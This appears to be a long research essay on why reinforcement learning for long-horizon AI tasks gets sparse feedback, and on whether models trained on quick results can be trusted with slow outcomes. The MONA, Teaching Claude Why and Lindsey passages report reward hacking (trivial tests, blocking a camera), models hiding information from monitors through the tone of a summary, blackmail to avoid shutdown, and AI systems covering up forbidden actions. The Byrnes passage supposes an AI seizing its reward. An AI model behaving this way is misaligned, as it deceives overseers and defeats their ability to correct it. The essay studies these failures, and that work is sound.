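*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much information each stage of training provides. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A well-trained model that also uses the preceding text needs only about 3, so it learns at most about 3 bits from each token of pre-training.

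A verdict of success or failure provides much less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict contains

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and 0.08 bits when p is 1 or 99 per cent. It does not depend on how much the model wrote before the verdict.

| Kind of training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
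| Pre-training, later stages | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Hard reasoning problems | Over 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Long tasks for AI agents in 2025 | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The second row is based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition. The third row is Ord's guess for programming tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By these figures, pre-training can provide about 30,000 times as much information per token as the reasoning problems, and 3 million times as much as the long tasks. Ord also quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from month-long projects would be a slow way to make progress.

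Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either stage. Developers can also give marks for partial success, which provides more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. Some bits are also more valuable than others. For example, it is more useful to learn whether a program works than to learn the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

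Reinforcement learning had already produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite its sparse feedback. Ord guesses that it worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. He expects it to bring fewer unplanned abilities than pre-training did, since pre-training covered thousands of subjects that developers had no particular interest in.

### How much data a longer task needs

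Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had accounted for a similar concern in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. She defined a task's "effective horizon length" as the amount of data it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. This might be a single token for predicting text and months of business data for running a company.

In her forecast, the data needed for training grew in proportion to this length. If a model needs a billion such comparisons and each takes one second of experience, the total is about 32 years, which many copies of the model can get through quickly. If each takes a day, the total is 2.7 million years.

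Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested one part of this idea on a deliberately simple task. At each step, a small model saw a handwritten digit and named it, earning 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward came at once, and naming one digit had no effect on the next. But the researchers set the learning algorithm to credit each reward to earlier answers as well, with weights that faded over a chosen number of steps, h. They varied h from 1, where only the latest answer got credit, to 256. The number of digits that a model needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy followed the formula

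data needed = a + b × h

Here a is roughly the data needed when every reward goes to the right answer, and b is the extra data needed for each additional step. If a is 1 million and b is 10,000, raising h from 1 to 256 increases the data needed from 1.01 million to 3.56 million digits, a factor of about 3.5. The data needed becomes nearly proportional to h only when b × h is much larger than a, and Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether realistic tasks ever reach that point. The formula also fitted less well at short horizons, where the data needed sometimes fell as h rose, probably because of the training settings.

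Like the factory manager who misjudged the delay, this learner credited results to the wrong actions, and the experiment measured how much this hurt its learning. Long tasks can also require a learner to get many steps right before it receives any reward, a difficulty the experiment left out.

### Changing only the number of steps

Longer tasks usually require harder reasoning, so a model that fails at them may have trouble with the length or the reasoning. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing only the number of actions while keeping the rules and the type of reasoning the same. Their tasks were Sudoku, where more empty cells mean more moves; Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a traffic jam; and shopping on a simulated website. According to a note on labindex, they did most of the training on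 Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers, and checked their findings on a version with 4 billion and on commercial models including GPT-5-mini.

Length alone was enough to make training unstable, and on the longer versions the models' performance could collapse. One reason is that errors accumulate. If they are independent, the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as a task gets longer:

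| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 82% | 64% |

At 90 per cent accuracy per step, the model completes a 45-step puzzle about once in 115 attempts, so it has few successes to learn from. Failed attempts also give misleading feedback, because when an attempt goes wrong at step 45, the algorithm discourages all 45 steps, even though the first 44 may have been right.

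*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows the same problem in Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. The researchers changed a model's internal numbers slightly in various directions and recorded its success rate. These changes made less difference on longer puzzles, so good changes were harder to tell from bad ones, which is the difficulty Cotra's definition was meant to capture.

Kim and colleagues stabilised training by letting the model combine several moves into one action, such as filling three cells at once, or by dividing the task into subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three box. Models trained on shortened tasks also did better on longer ones. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. The figures in the table may explain this. If training on short puzzles raises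 accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent, success on the 45-step puzzles rises from 0.9 to 64 per cent. The summary also reports that the models still struggled when a puzzle required a technique they had not met in training.

A subgoal is a kind of early measure. Completing a box in Sudoku is a perfect one because a program can check the box against the solution, but there is no answer key for the first eight years of a child's education.

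Skill on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned to complete every four-step task but completed only 25 per cent of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. If errors were independent, a model that completed every four-step task should complete nearly every eight-step one. The model learned by copying correct examples instead of by trial and error, and the longer tasks gave it more material to keep track of, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

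### Building long problems out of short ones

Developers have plenty of short problems with known answers and few long ones. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems by chaining short ones, so that each answer supplied a number for the next question. In one chain, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and makes $10. The next question sets the price of a wallet at ten times this amount, and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it if she has half the price and her relatives give her another $45. The answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man sends to each of two friends twice a week, and the last question asks how many pages he writes in a year. The model gets a reward only for the final answer, 1,040.

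The researchers started with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five. They compared this with other ways of spending the same amount of computation on training a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new chains:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
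| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Only the gradual method brought large gains at every length beyond a single problem. Training only on chains of five made the model slightly worse at them, because it almost never got the reward. Training on short chains made success on the next length common enough to learn from. For example, after training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6 per cent of chains of four, up from 6.7 per cent at the start.

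The first row also shows that success on long tasks depends on more than accuracy per step. The model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 39 per cent of chains of five, but it solved only 3.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks require skills that practice on single problems doesn't teach, such as keeping track of earlier results.

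They also proved, in a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the task's length when training starts with the full task. If each link has a 50 per cent chance of success, a chain of ten links succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With gradual training, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget the earlier links. The method can also work with fewer long examples than short ones, but training then takes more computation.

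These results are relevant to Ord's guess that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills. After training on gradually longer chains of school mathematics, the model solved 47.1 per cent of logic problems, up from 22.9 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems had lowered that score to 12.4 per cent. The model trained on chains also improved from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, but it became slightly worse at geometry. How widely training helps may therefore depend on how developers construct the tasks, as well as on how many bits each verdict provides.

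Other papers have reached similar conclusions by related methods. *R-Horizon* (2025) also joins short problems into long ones for training and testing. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research assistant that uses search tools. When the developers allowed it 75 turns from the start, its results got worse as training continued, so they began with fewer turns and raised the limit as it improved. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that about 0.2 per cent of attempts were usable for training when rewards were given only at the end, compared with about 95 per cent under its own method. The scarcity that Ord described therefore depends partly on the training method.

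### A working week of human effort

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of progress on long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates a time for tasks that nobody completes.
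2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A simple curve of this type is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets the steepness. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 91 per cent of four-hour tasks. The model itself may need much less than 40 hours for a 40-hour task, because the horizon measures the human work it can replace and not the time it runs.

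In 2019 the best models could complete tasks that take people a few seconds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months.

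Cotra, who now works at METR, was surprised by the speed of progress. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66. A horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, in late 2026 would be near the top of the range she had thought likely.

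Models progressed from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take a working week with little feedback from slow outcomes. They learned most of what they know one token at a time, then practised on tasks that a program could check quickly. The effective horizon of their training was therefore much shorter than the tasks they can now do, a possibility that Cotra's 2020 forecast had allowed for. Her definition of the effective horizon still makes sense, but the length of a task turned out to be a poor guide to the data needed to learn it.

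The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) also acknowledged in January that even the revised task set it was then using contained relatively few tasks that the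 newest models couldn't do.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. These two tests mainly involve poorly defined success, since the staff could score a design as soon as they read it.

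### Steps and calendar time

A task can be long because it takes many steps or because the world takes a long time to respond. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and the other 96 actions changed nothing outside the system. A faster computer could have cut the 22 minutes to five, but if the message offended a customer who then left, the company might not find out for months.

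Research on long tasks mostly concerns the first kind of length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from its memory between sessions. Developers can improve a model in all three respects without waiting for anything outside the computer. Calendar time is different:

| Task | What makes it long | Time until the verdict | Can faster computers shorten the wait? |
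|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 45 empty cells | Number of moves | Seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Software project of one working week | Amount of work | Perhaps hours | Yes |
| Trial of a drug for a slow disease | Course of the disease | Years | Hardly |
| Teaching method judged by life at thirty | Growing up | Over 20 years | No |

In METR's tests and the training experiments, no result takes years to judge. They provide strong evidence that models can learn to do long pieces of work from quick feedback, but they don't test whether the work has good effects decades later. Researchers also disagree about what aims such models would bring to long tasks.

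If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, in three years it would grow from 40 hours to about 40,000, which is 20 years of full-time work. A model might finish that work in weeks. In that time it could analyse every record a school system holds and redesign the whole curriculum, but it would still take 20 years to see how pupils who started the new curriculum at ten were doing at thirty. A 40-year career would still have room for only two such cycles.

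Simulation can replace calendar time when people know the rules that produce the outcome. A program can play millions of games of Go in a few days because the computer applies the rules and works out who won. To simulate a childhood, developers would already need to know how a child's experiences at ten affect her life at thirty, which is what they hoped to learn from the simulation.

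## Whether AI trained on quick results can be trusted with slow ones

Models that learned mostly from quick feedback can now do a working week of software development. A school system might want to use one for decisions whose results take 20 years to appear, such as what to teach ten-year-olds. The school system would have to trust the model's aims as well as its skill, because a skilled planner with the wrong aim could affect 20 years of pupils before anyone saw the results.

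Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, debated this with Christiano online in 2021. Both thought a model trained on short tasks might also be good at long ones, but they disagreed about what it would aim for when doing them.

Ngo expected a general habit of following instructions to carry over from short tasks to long ones. He argued that an aim tied to one task is too vague over longer periods, since reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. "Do what this person asks" applies to both. Every training task also includes instructions, while early in training the model may have no concept of the ratings people give it. It also isn't yet good enough at fooling people for the difference between following instructions and getting high ratings to matter.

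Christiano thought the model could just as easily learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. That aim fits the training at least as well, because it earns a better score whenever a rater is mistaken. He added that models were already responding to quirks in how people label and evaluate their work. On most short tasks the two aims produce the same behaviour, so developers can't tell from the scores which one a model has learned.

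### A week, a year and a century

Ngo's case depends partly on deployment feedback, the slower and costlier judgements that developers use to decide whether to release, keep or withdraw a system. One participant in the discussion guessed that each judgement could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback, since developers need few of them. Ngo imagined academic disciplines in which thousands of people spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A model that had never trained on their findings would have had no practice at fooling those researchers.

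Christiano suggested a test case. Suppose people rate an AI's work after a week during training and check it again after a year, but what they care about is how they would judge it after a century. He considered this much easier than the real situation, in which people can hardly define what they care about. For an AI that advises a school system, the result would depend on its aim:

| The AI's aim | Rating after a week | Review after a year | Judgement after a century |
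|---|---|---|---|
| To follow its instructions | Good | Good | Good if the instructions were |
| To get a high rating after a week | Good | Often poor | Often poor |
| To get a high rating whenever people check | Good | Good | Unknown |

The one-year review exposes a model that works only for the weekly rating, but a model that follows instructions and one that seeks high ratings at every check both pass it.

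Ngo's view implies that most models that pass are following instructions. Few aims produce good results both in training and in a very different evaluation later, so an aim of getting high ratings would have to be quite specific to do both. He also thought that trial and error over years is too slow to push models far towards fooling that evaluation.

Christiano expected developers to find ways of training towards the review. They would try one method after another until a model passed, and could train other models to predict the review's verdicts. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. Such developers would stop at the first model that passed, whichever of the two aims it had.

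Suppose that among models with good weekly ratings, 50 per cent follow instructions, 40 per cent seek only the weekly rating and 10 per cent seek high ratings at every check. If the review catches all the models that seek only the weekly rating and no others, 83 per cent of those that pass follow instructions. If the shares start at 30, 40 and 30 per cent, only half of those that pass follow instructions. Repeating the review every year wouldn't improve these figures, because the remaining models would all pass again.

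Nobody has measured how often training gives an AI the kind of aim its developers intend. Christiano's estimates of the chance that developers who try hard will succeed ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, depending on whether he was arguing with a pessimist or an optimist.

He also pointed out that the gap between months and years is small on a logarithmic scale. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month. If a model's skill carries over from seconds to months, it may well carry over to years. A century, in turn, is only 50 times as long as two years. But Christiano added that a model's skill could carry over to longer tasks without carrying over from what people can measure to what they actually want.

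Ngo claimed only that a model which works well for a year probably won't go wrong badly enough to cause a disaster, not that it will have the right aims forever. If people have used it mainly for separate tasks, a systematic plan to deceive them would require aims very far from the intended ones. This is somewhat reassuring about a sudden takeover, but less so about a curriculum that looks fine every year and leaves pupils worse off at thirty, because that harm doesn't require a plan to deceive.

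### Early signs of long-term success

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted in 2022 that AI would gain a large advantage over people in long-term strategy. Barak gave a reason in a discussion with Christiano. He roughly estimated that training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes about 100 billion adjustments, each based on a score. The scores therefore have to come from short, limited tasks.

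Barak expected that AI systems that work independently for long periods would consist of parts that make visible progress in the short term. For example, a self-driving car would cross the United States by completing many short drives, and nobody would train it by rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles.

Christiano agreed that this was the most likely course and that AI would be worse at complex skills that people can judge only over long periods. But he thought a model could still pursue long-term goals. Models learn a lot about slow processes from text, even though they learn it one token at a time, and can use this knowledge in a plan. He also reported the view that people are bad at long-term tasks too, so the shortage of feedback may not disadvantage AI. On this view, much of what looks like long-term strategy is ordinary reasoning about a distant date, which a person or a model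 can practise on any subject.

He also reported the view that almost all long tasks offer rich early feedback to those who know what to look for. A chess player doesn't need to finish a game to see that a position is bad. Boston's preschool lottery gives this view some support, because behaviour in high school was a better sign of the later benefits than state test scores. But the researchers could tell this only because they also knew who had gone to college. Chess players likewise learned to judge positions from many finished games. The long-term outcomes of a new technology aren't known yet, so people have to guess which early signs matter.

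### Rewards that come after a year

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, considers a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. He points out that the obvious training method would take too long, because each round means letting the model act, waiting a year and rewarding it according to the profit. In ten years, the developers could make at most ten successive corrections, however many copies of the model they ran at once.

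The developers could instead reward the model today for behaviour that they expect to lead to profit later. Carlsmith thinks the model may then learn to please its assessors, which is what worries Christiano, or may acquire a real long-term aim, but the wrong one. An assessor might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. A reward based on the results after three years could distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones. Training of this kind also gives a model practice in reasoning about the distant future, which could make it easier for unintended long-term aims to form.

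In a later essay on using AI for alignment research, he again listed scarce, slow-to-collect long-term data among the obstacles. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people reached the Moon without training on Moon landings. They had a long-term goal and the same brains people had always had.

The Apollo programme is good evidence that people can succeed at a long task they have never done before, but it also had a great deal of early feedback. Engineers tested engines on the ground, Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed most of the landing five months later. Everyone could also recognise success at once. People who redesign childhood education can't rehearse their changes this way, and they may still disagree about the result once they have it.

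Byrnes then described how an AI might pursue a long-term goal without training on long tasks. Its owner gives it $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the $1 billion, waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand, and then presses a button that delivers the reward. An AI that cared only about the button would have good reason to run an honest business as long as it expected the checks to catch any cheating. Byrnes thinks this approach could automate much of the economy very profitably but would not make AI safe, because an AI that became able to seize the button or manipulate its owner would have a reason to do so.

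The year of checks has another limit, unrelated to a takeover. It would catch fraud that comes to light within a year, but it would pass a product like DES, whose harm took about 26 years to appear.

### Judging each step of a long decision

Developers can avoid the wait by judging how an AI does its work instead of how the work turns out, as Ought, a non-profit research organisation, proposed in 2022. This approach, called process supervision, trains an AI on whether each step looks sound to an overseer, whereas outcome supervision trains it on the final result.

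People already trust some long projects without having seen similar ones succeed. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Outcome supervision would train an AI business adviser on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires. Process supervision would instead train it to propose decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools for checking them thoroughly.

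The method depends on breaking a long task into short ones that make sense separately. Ought illustrates this with a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. A ministry could use much the same procedure to decide whether children should start a foreign language at six:

1. The AI states which outcomes matter and which lessons the language would replace.
2. It searches for studies of early language teaching.
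3. For each study, it answers a few short questions. Were the pupils similar? Did the researchers assign them at random? Does the study have serious flaws?
4. It discards the studies that fail these checks.
5. It combines the results of the rest. If none are left, it broadens the question and searches again.

An overseer could check any of these steps within hours and use the results as training feedback, even though the pupils won't be adults for decades. The checks can't make up for missing evidence, so if no study followed the pupils into adulthood, the answer will be uncertain even if every step is done perfectly.

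Ought expected developers to face strong pressure to return to outcome supervision. Training all the parts of a system together on one overall measure nearly always improves that measure, but the parts gradually stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Systems trained this way had already beaten more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. Developers have largely given in to the pressure in mathematics and programming, where training often rewards only the final answer. When outcomes are slow, developers could be tempted to train on an early measure instead.

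### Experiments with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method on small problems. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training credits the action at step i with all the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. An action that earns nothing now can therefore score well by making a larger reward possible later, even if no person understands how. MONA credits the action only with

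rᵢ + aᵢ

where a is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from what happened.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for the share of them that its program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests.

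Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. When a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asked for $5,000, the model summarised her finances favourably, but it described an otherwise identical English applicant in more doubtful terms. The monitor did not detect this, and the model scored higher than it could have without the information. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The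 model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible from the permitted facts, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

Christiano had warned in the exchange with Barak that developers who penalise suspicious steps while still rewarding success are likely to teach a model to hide its plans. The loan experiment seems to show this, but the penalty may not have been the cause. The researchers once accidentally reversed it, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone. Rewarding success at the final decision was apparently enough to teach the model to do this. It may have avoided naming nationalities because of its earlier training.

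In the third experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. A program that delivered one box in ten steps would score 0.90, while one that took 20 steps to block the camera and deliver two would score 1.80. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary method led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

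An overseer with imperfect foresight could also work, within limits. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the program had to take more future rewards into account to do the task well. Looking further ahead also made cheating more likely, but even with large errors they could find a setting that gave good performance without cheating.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision after reading the summary. The model in training soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to that copy through the summary's tone. If a ministry used MONA, its overseers could study how past reforms turned out to improve their foresight, but rewarding the AI for the results of its own proposals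 would restore the incentive to cheat.

### When overseers lack foresight

MONA removes the need to wait for the outcome, but someone still has to know which steps lead to good outcomes. The breeder's equation shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an AI offers ten proposals and an overseer picks the one that looks best. If the overseer's judgement correlated perfectly with the late outcome, the chosen proposal would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be about 0.46 standard deviations. With no correlation, there would be no gain, even though every step would still look sensible.

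In the experiments, the researchers knew what good behaviour was and could build an overseer that recognised it. Heath replaced this perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. It rewarded each action according to the difference between two models' predictions, one of whether the action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other of whether it belonged to cheating. The best system trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little practice more than a flaw in the method. For the same reason, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer would prevent it in a fully trained system.

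Byrnes accepts that process supervision removes one incentive to seek power, but expects it to reduce performance a great deal. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel for its bolts. The question may be excellent, but an overseer can't know this without understanding much of the project so far. To steer the AI, the overseer must also be able to pick that question over a thousand others that sound equally reasonable but wouldn't help. In the extreme case, checking a step takes as much work as doing the project again.

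Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this. They think MONA would be very unlikely to find a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo once played, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They advise against using MONA for present systems and recommend better monitoring first. Approval can take longer during training than it could in use, so an overseer could get help from a research team or a prediction market. But the helpers have to be trustworthy too. In the loan experiment, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the cheating.

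How much an AI's performance matters depends on how quickly its mistakes show. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If an AI proposes a baffling change to how children learn to read, nobody will know for years whether it is brilliant or harmful. An education ministry could reasonably give up some brilliant proposals to avoid harmful ones, since it would have few chances to correct its mistakes.

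The method also does not remove every kind of bad behaviour. An AI can deceive an overseer in a single step, as when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Byrnes adds that an AI may form long-term aims even if each reward covers only one step. To predict what an overseer will approve, it has to think about the consequences the overseer expects, and it could come to care about those consequences for their own sake.

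### How trained values carry over

Ngo and Christiano had little experimental evidence about which aims carry over from training. There is more now, though it covers different situations and not longer delays. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas. In each one the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of the model on different material and measured how often it misbehaved:

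| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

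The last row supports Ngo. The model had only given advice in conversations, yet its behaviour improved on a different kind of task, where it had to act for itself. The second row is closer to Christiano's worry. Every example showed an AI behaving well in a situation much like the test, yet about two thirds of the misbehaviour remained. So good behaviour in training can lead to quite different behaviour later, depending on what else the model learns from the examples.

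The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65 to 19 per cent. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

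In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of the model's intended values before training them on examples. Two models trained on the same examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed, so a developer who inspected only the examples couldn't have predicted the difference.

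Kutasov and colleagues also studied the effects of training on cases like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on invented dilemmas similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, training on cases like the test improved test results but not the results of separate audits. Such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. This is good evidence for Ngo's distinction, since deployment feedback stays informative only while developers keep it out of training.

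Later experience has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov's team showed that values can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on this happening.

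Lindsey describes another problem for process supervision. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. An overseer who approves each written step may therefore miss the thinking that produced it. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

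### Matching trust to the evidence

A ministry that considers using an AI to plan its curriculum could have several kinds of evidence about it, each of which justifies a different degree of trust:

| Evidence | What the ministry can reasonably trust | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on short tasks | The AI's skill at similar tasks | Its aims, and the late effects of its work |
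| Success on long tasks with quick checks | Its ability to carry out a long plan | Whether the plan is good for pupils |
| A one-year review that developers kept out of training | That serious harm is unlikely to appear within a year under similar conditions | Slower harm, and aims that lead to good reviews |
| An overseer's approval of every step | That the plan makes sense to a competent person | Whether that person's foresight is accurate |
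| Good behaviour in situations unlike the training | That some values carry over to new situations | Whether they last for years, or in situations nobody has tested |

These gaps partly overlap. A one-year review and an overseer could both miss a harm that appears after 15 years, so passing both isn't much better evidence about that harm than passing one. The ministry would learn more by adding a different kind of check, such as historical data on similar reforms or a comparison group that it follows into adulthood.

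How much the overseers need to trust the AI also depends on what they ask it to do. If it collects and summarises studies of past reforms, staff can check a sample of its work the same week, and high scores on similar tasks are relevant evidence of its reliability. If it proposes a curriculum that differs only slightly from one with known adult outcomes, the overseers have some basis for predicting the results. They have no such basis for a completely new curriculum, and even if three earlier ones had all turned out well, the failure rate could still be 60 per cent.

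## What studies show so far about AI's effects on children, institutions and science

Schools, hospitals and laboratories have used AI long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects directly, but most studies end within weeks or months. One of the longest on children, by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, covers 30 months. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, though only those since 2023 date from the age of chatbots. The outcomes that matter most take longer to appear:

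| Domain | Outcome that matters | When it would appear | Length of the main study | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's learning | Skills and work in adult life | About 2051, when today's five-year-olds turn thirty | 30 months | Homework marks rose and exam marks fell |
| Children's friendships | Close relationships in adult life | The 2040s | One survey at a single time | Young people with AI friends were lonelier, for unknown reasons |
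| Institutions | Whether people can still check and correct decisions | Perhaps decades, or suddenly when a system fails | Six months | Doctors used to AI found fewer growths without it |
| Science | Important discoveries | Often 15 years or more | 45 years, mostly before chatbots | AI users published more, on a narrower range of topics |

### Better practice, worse exams

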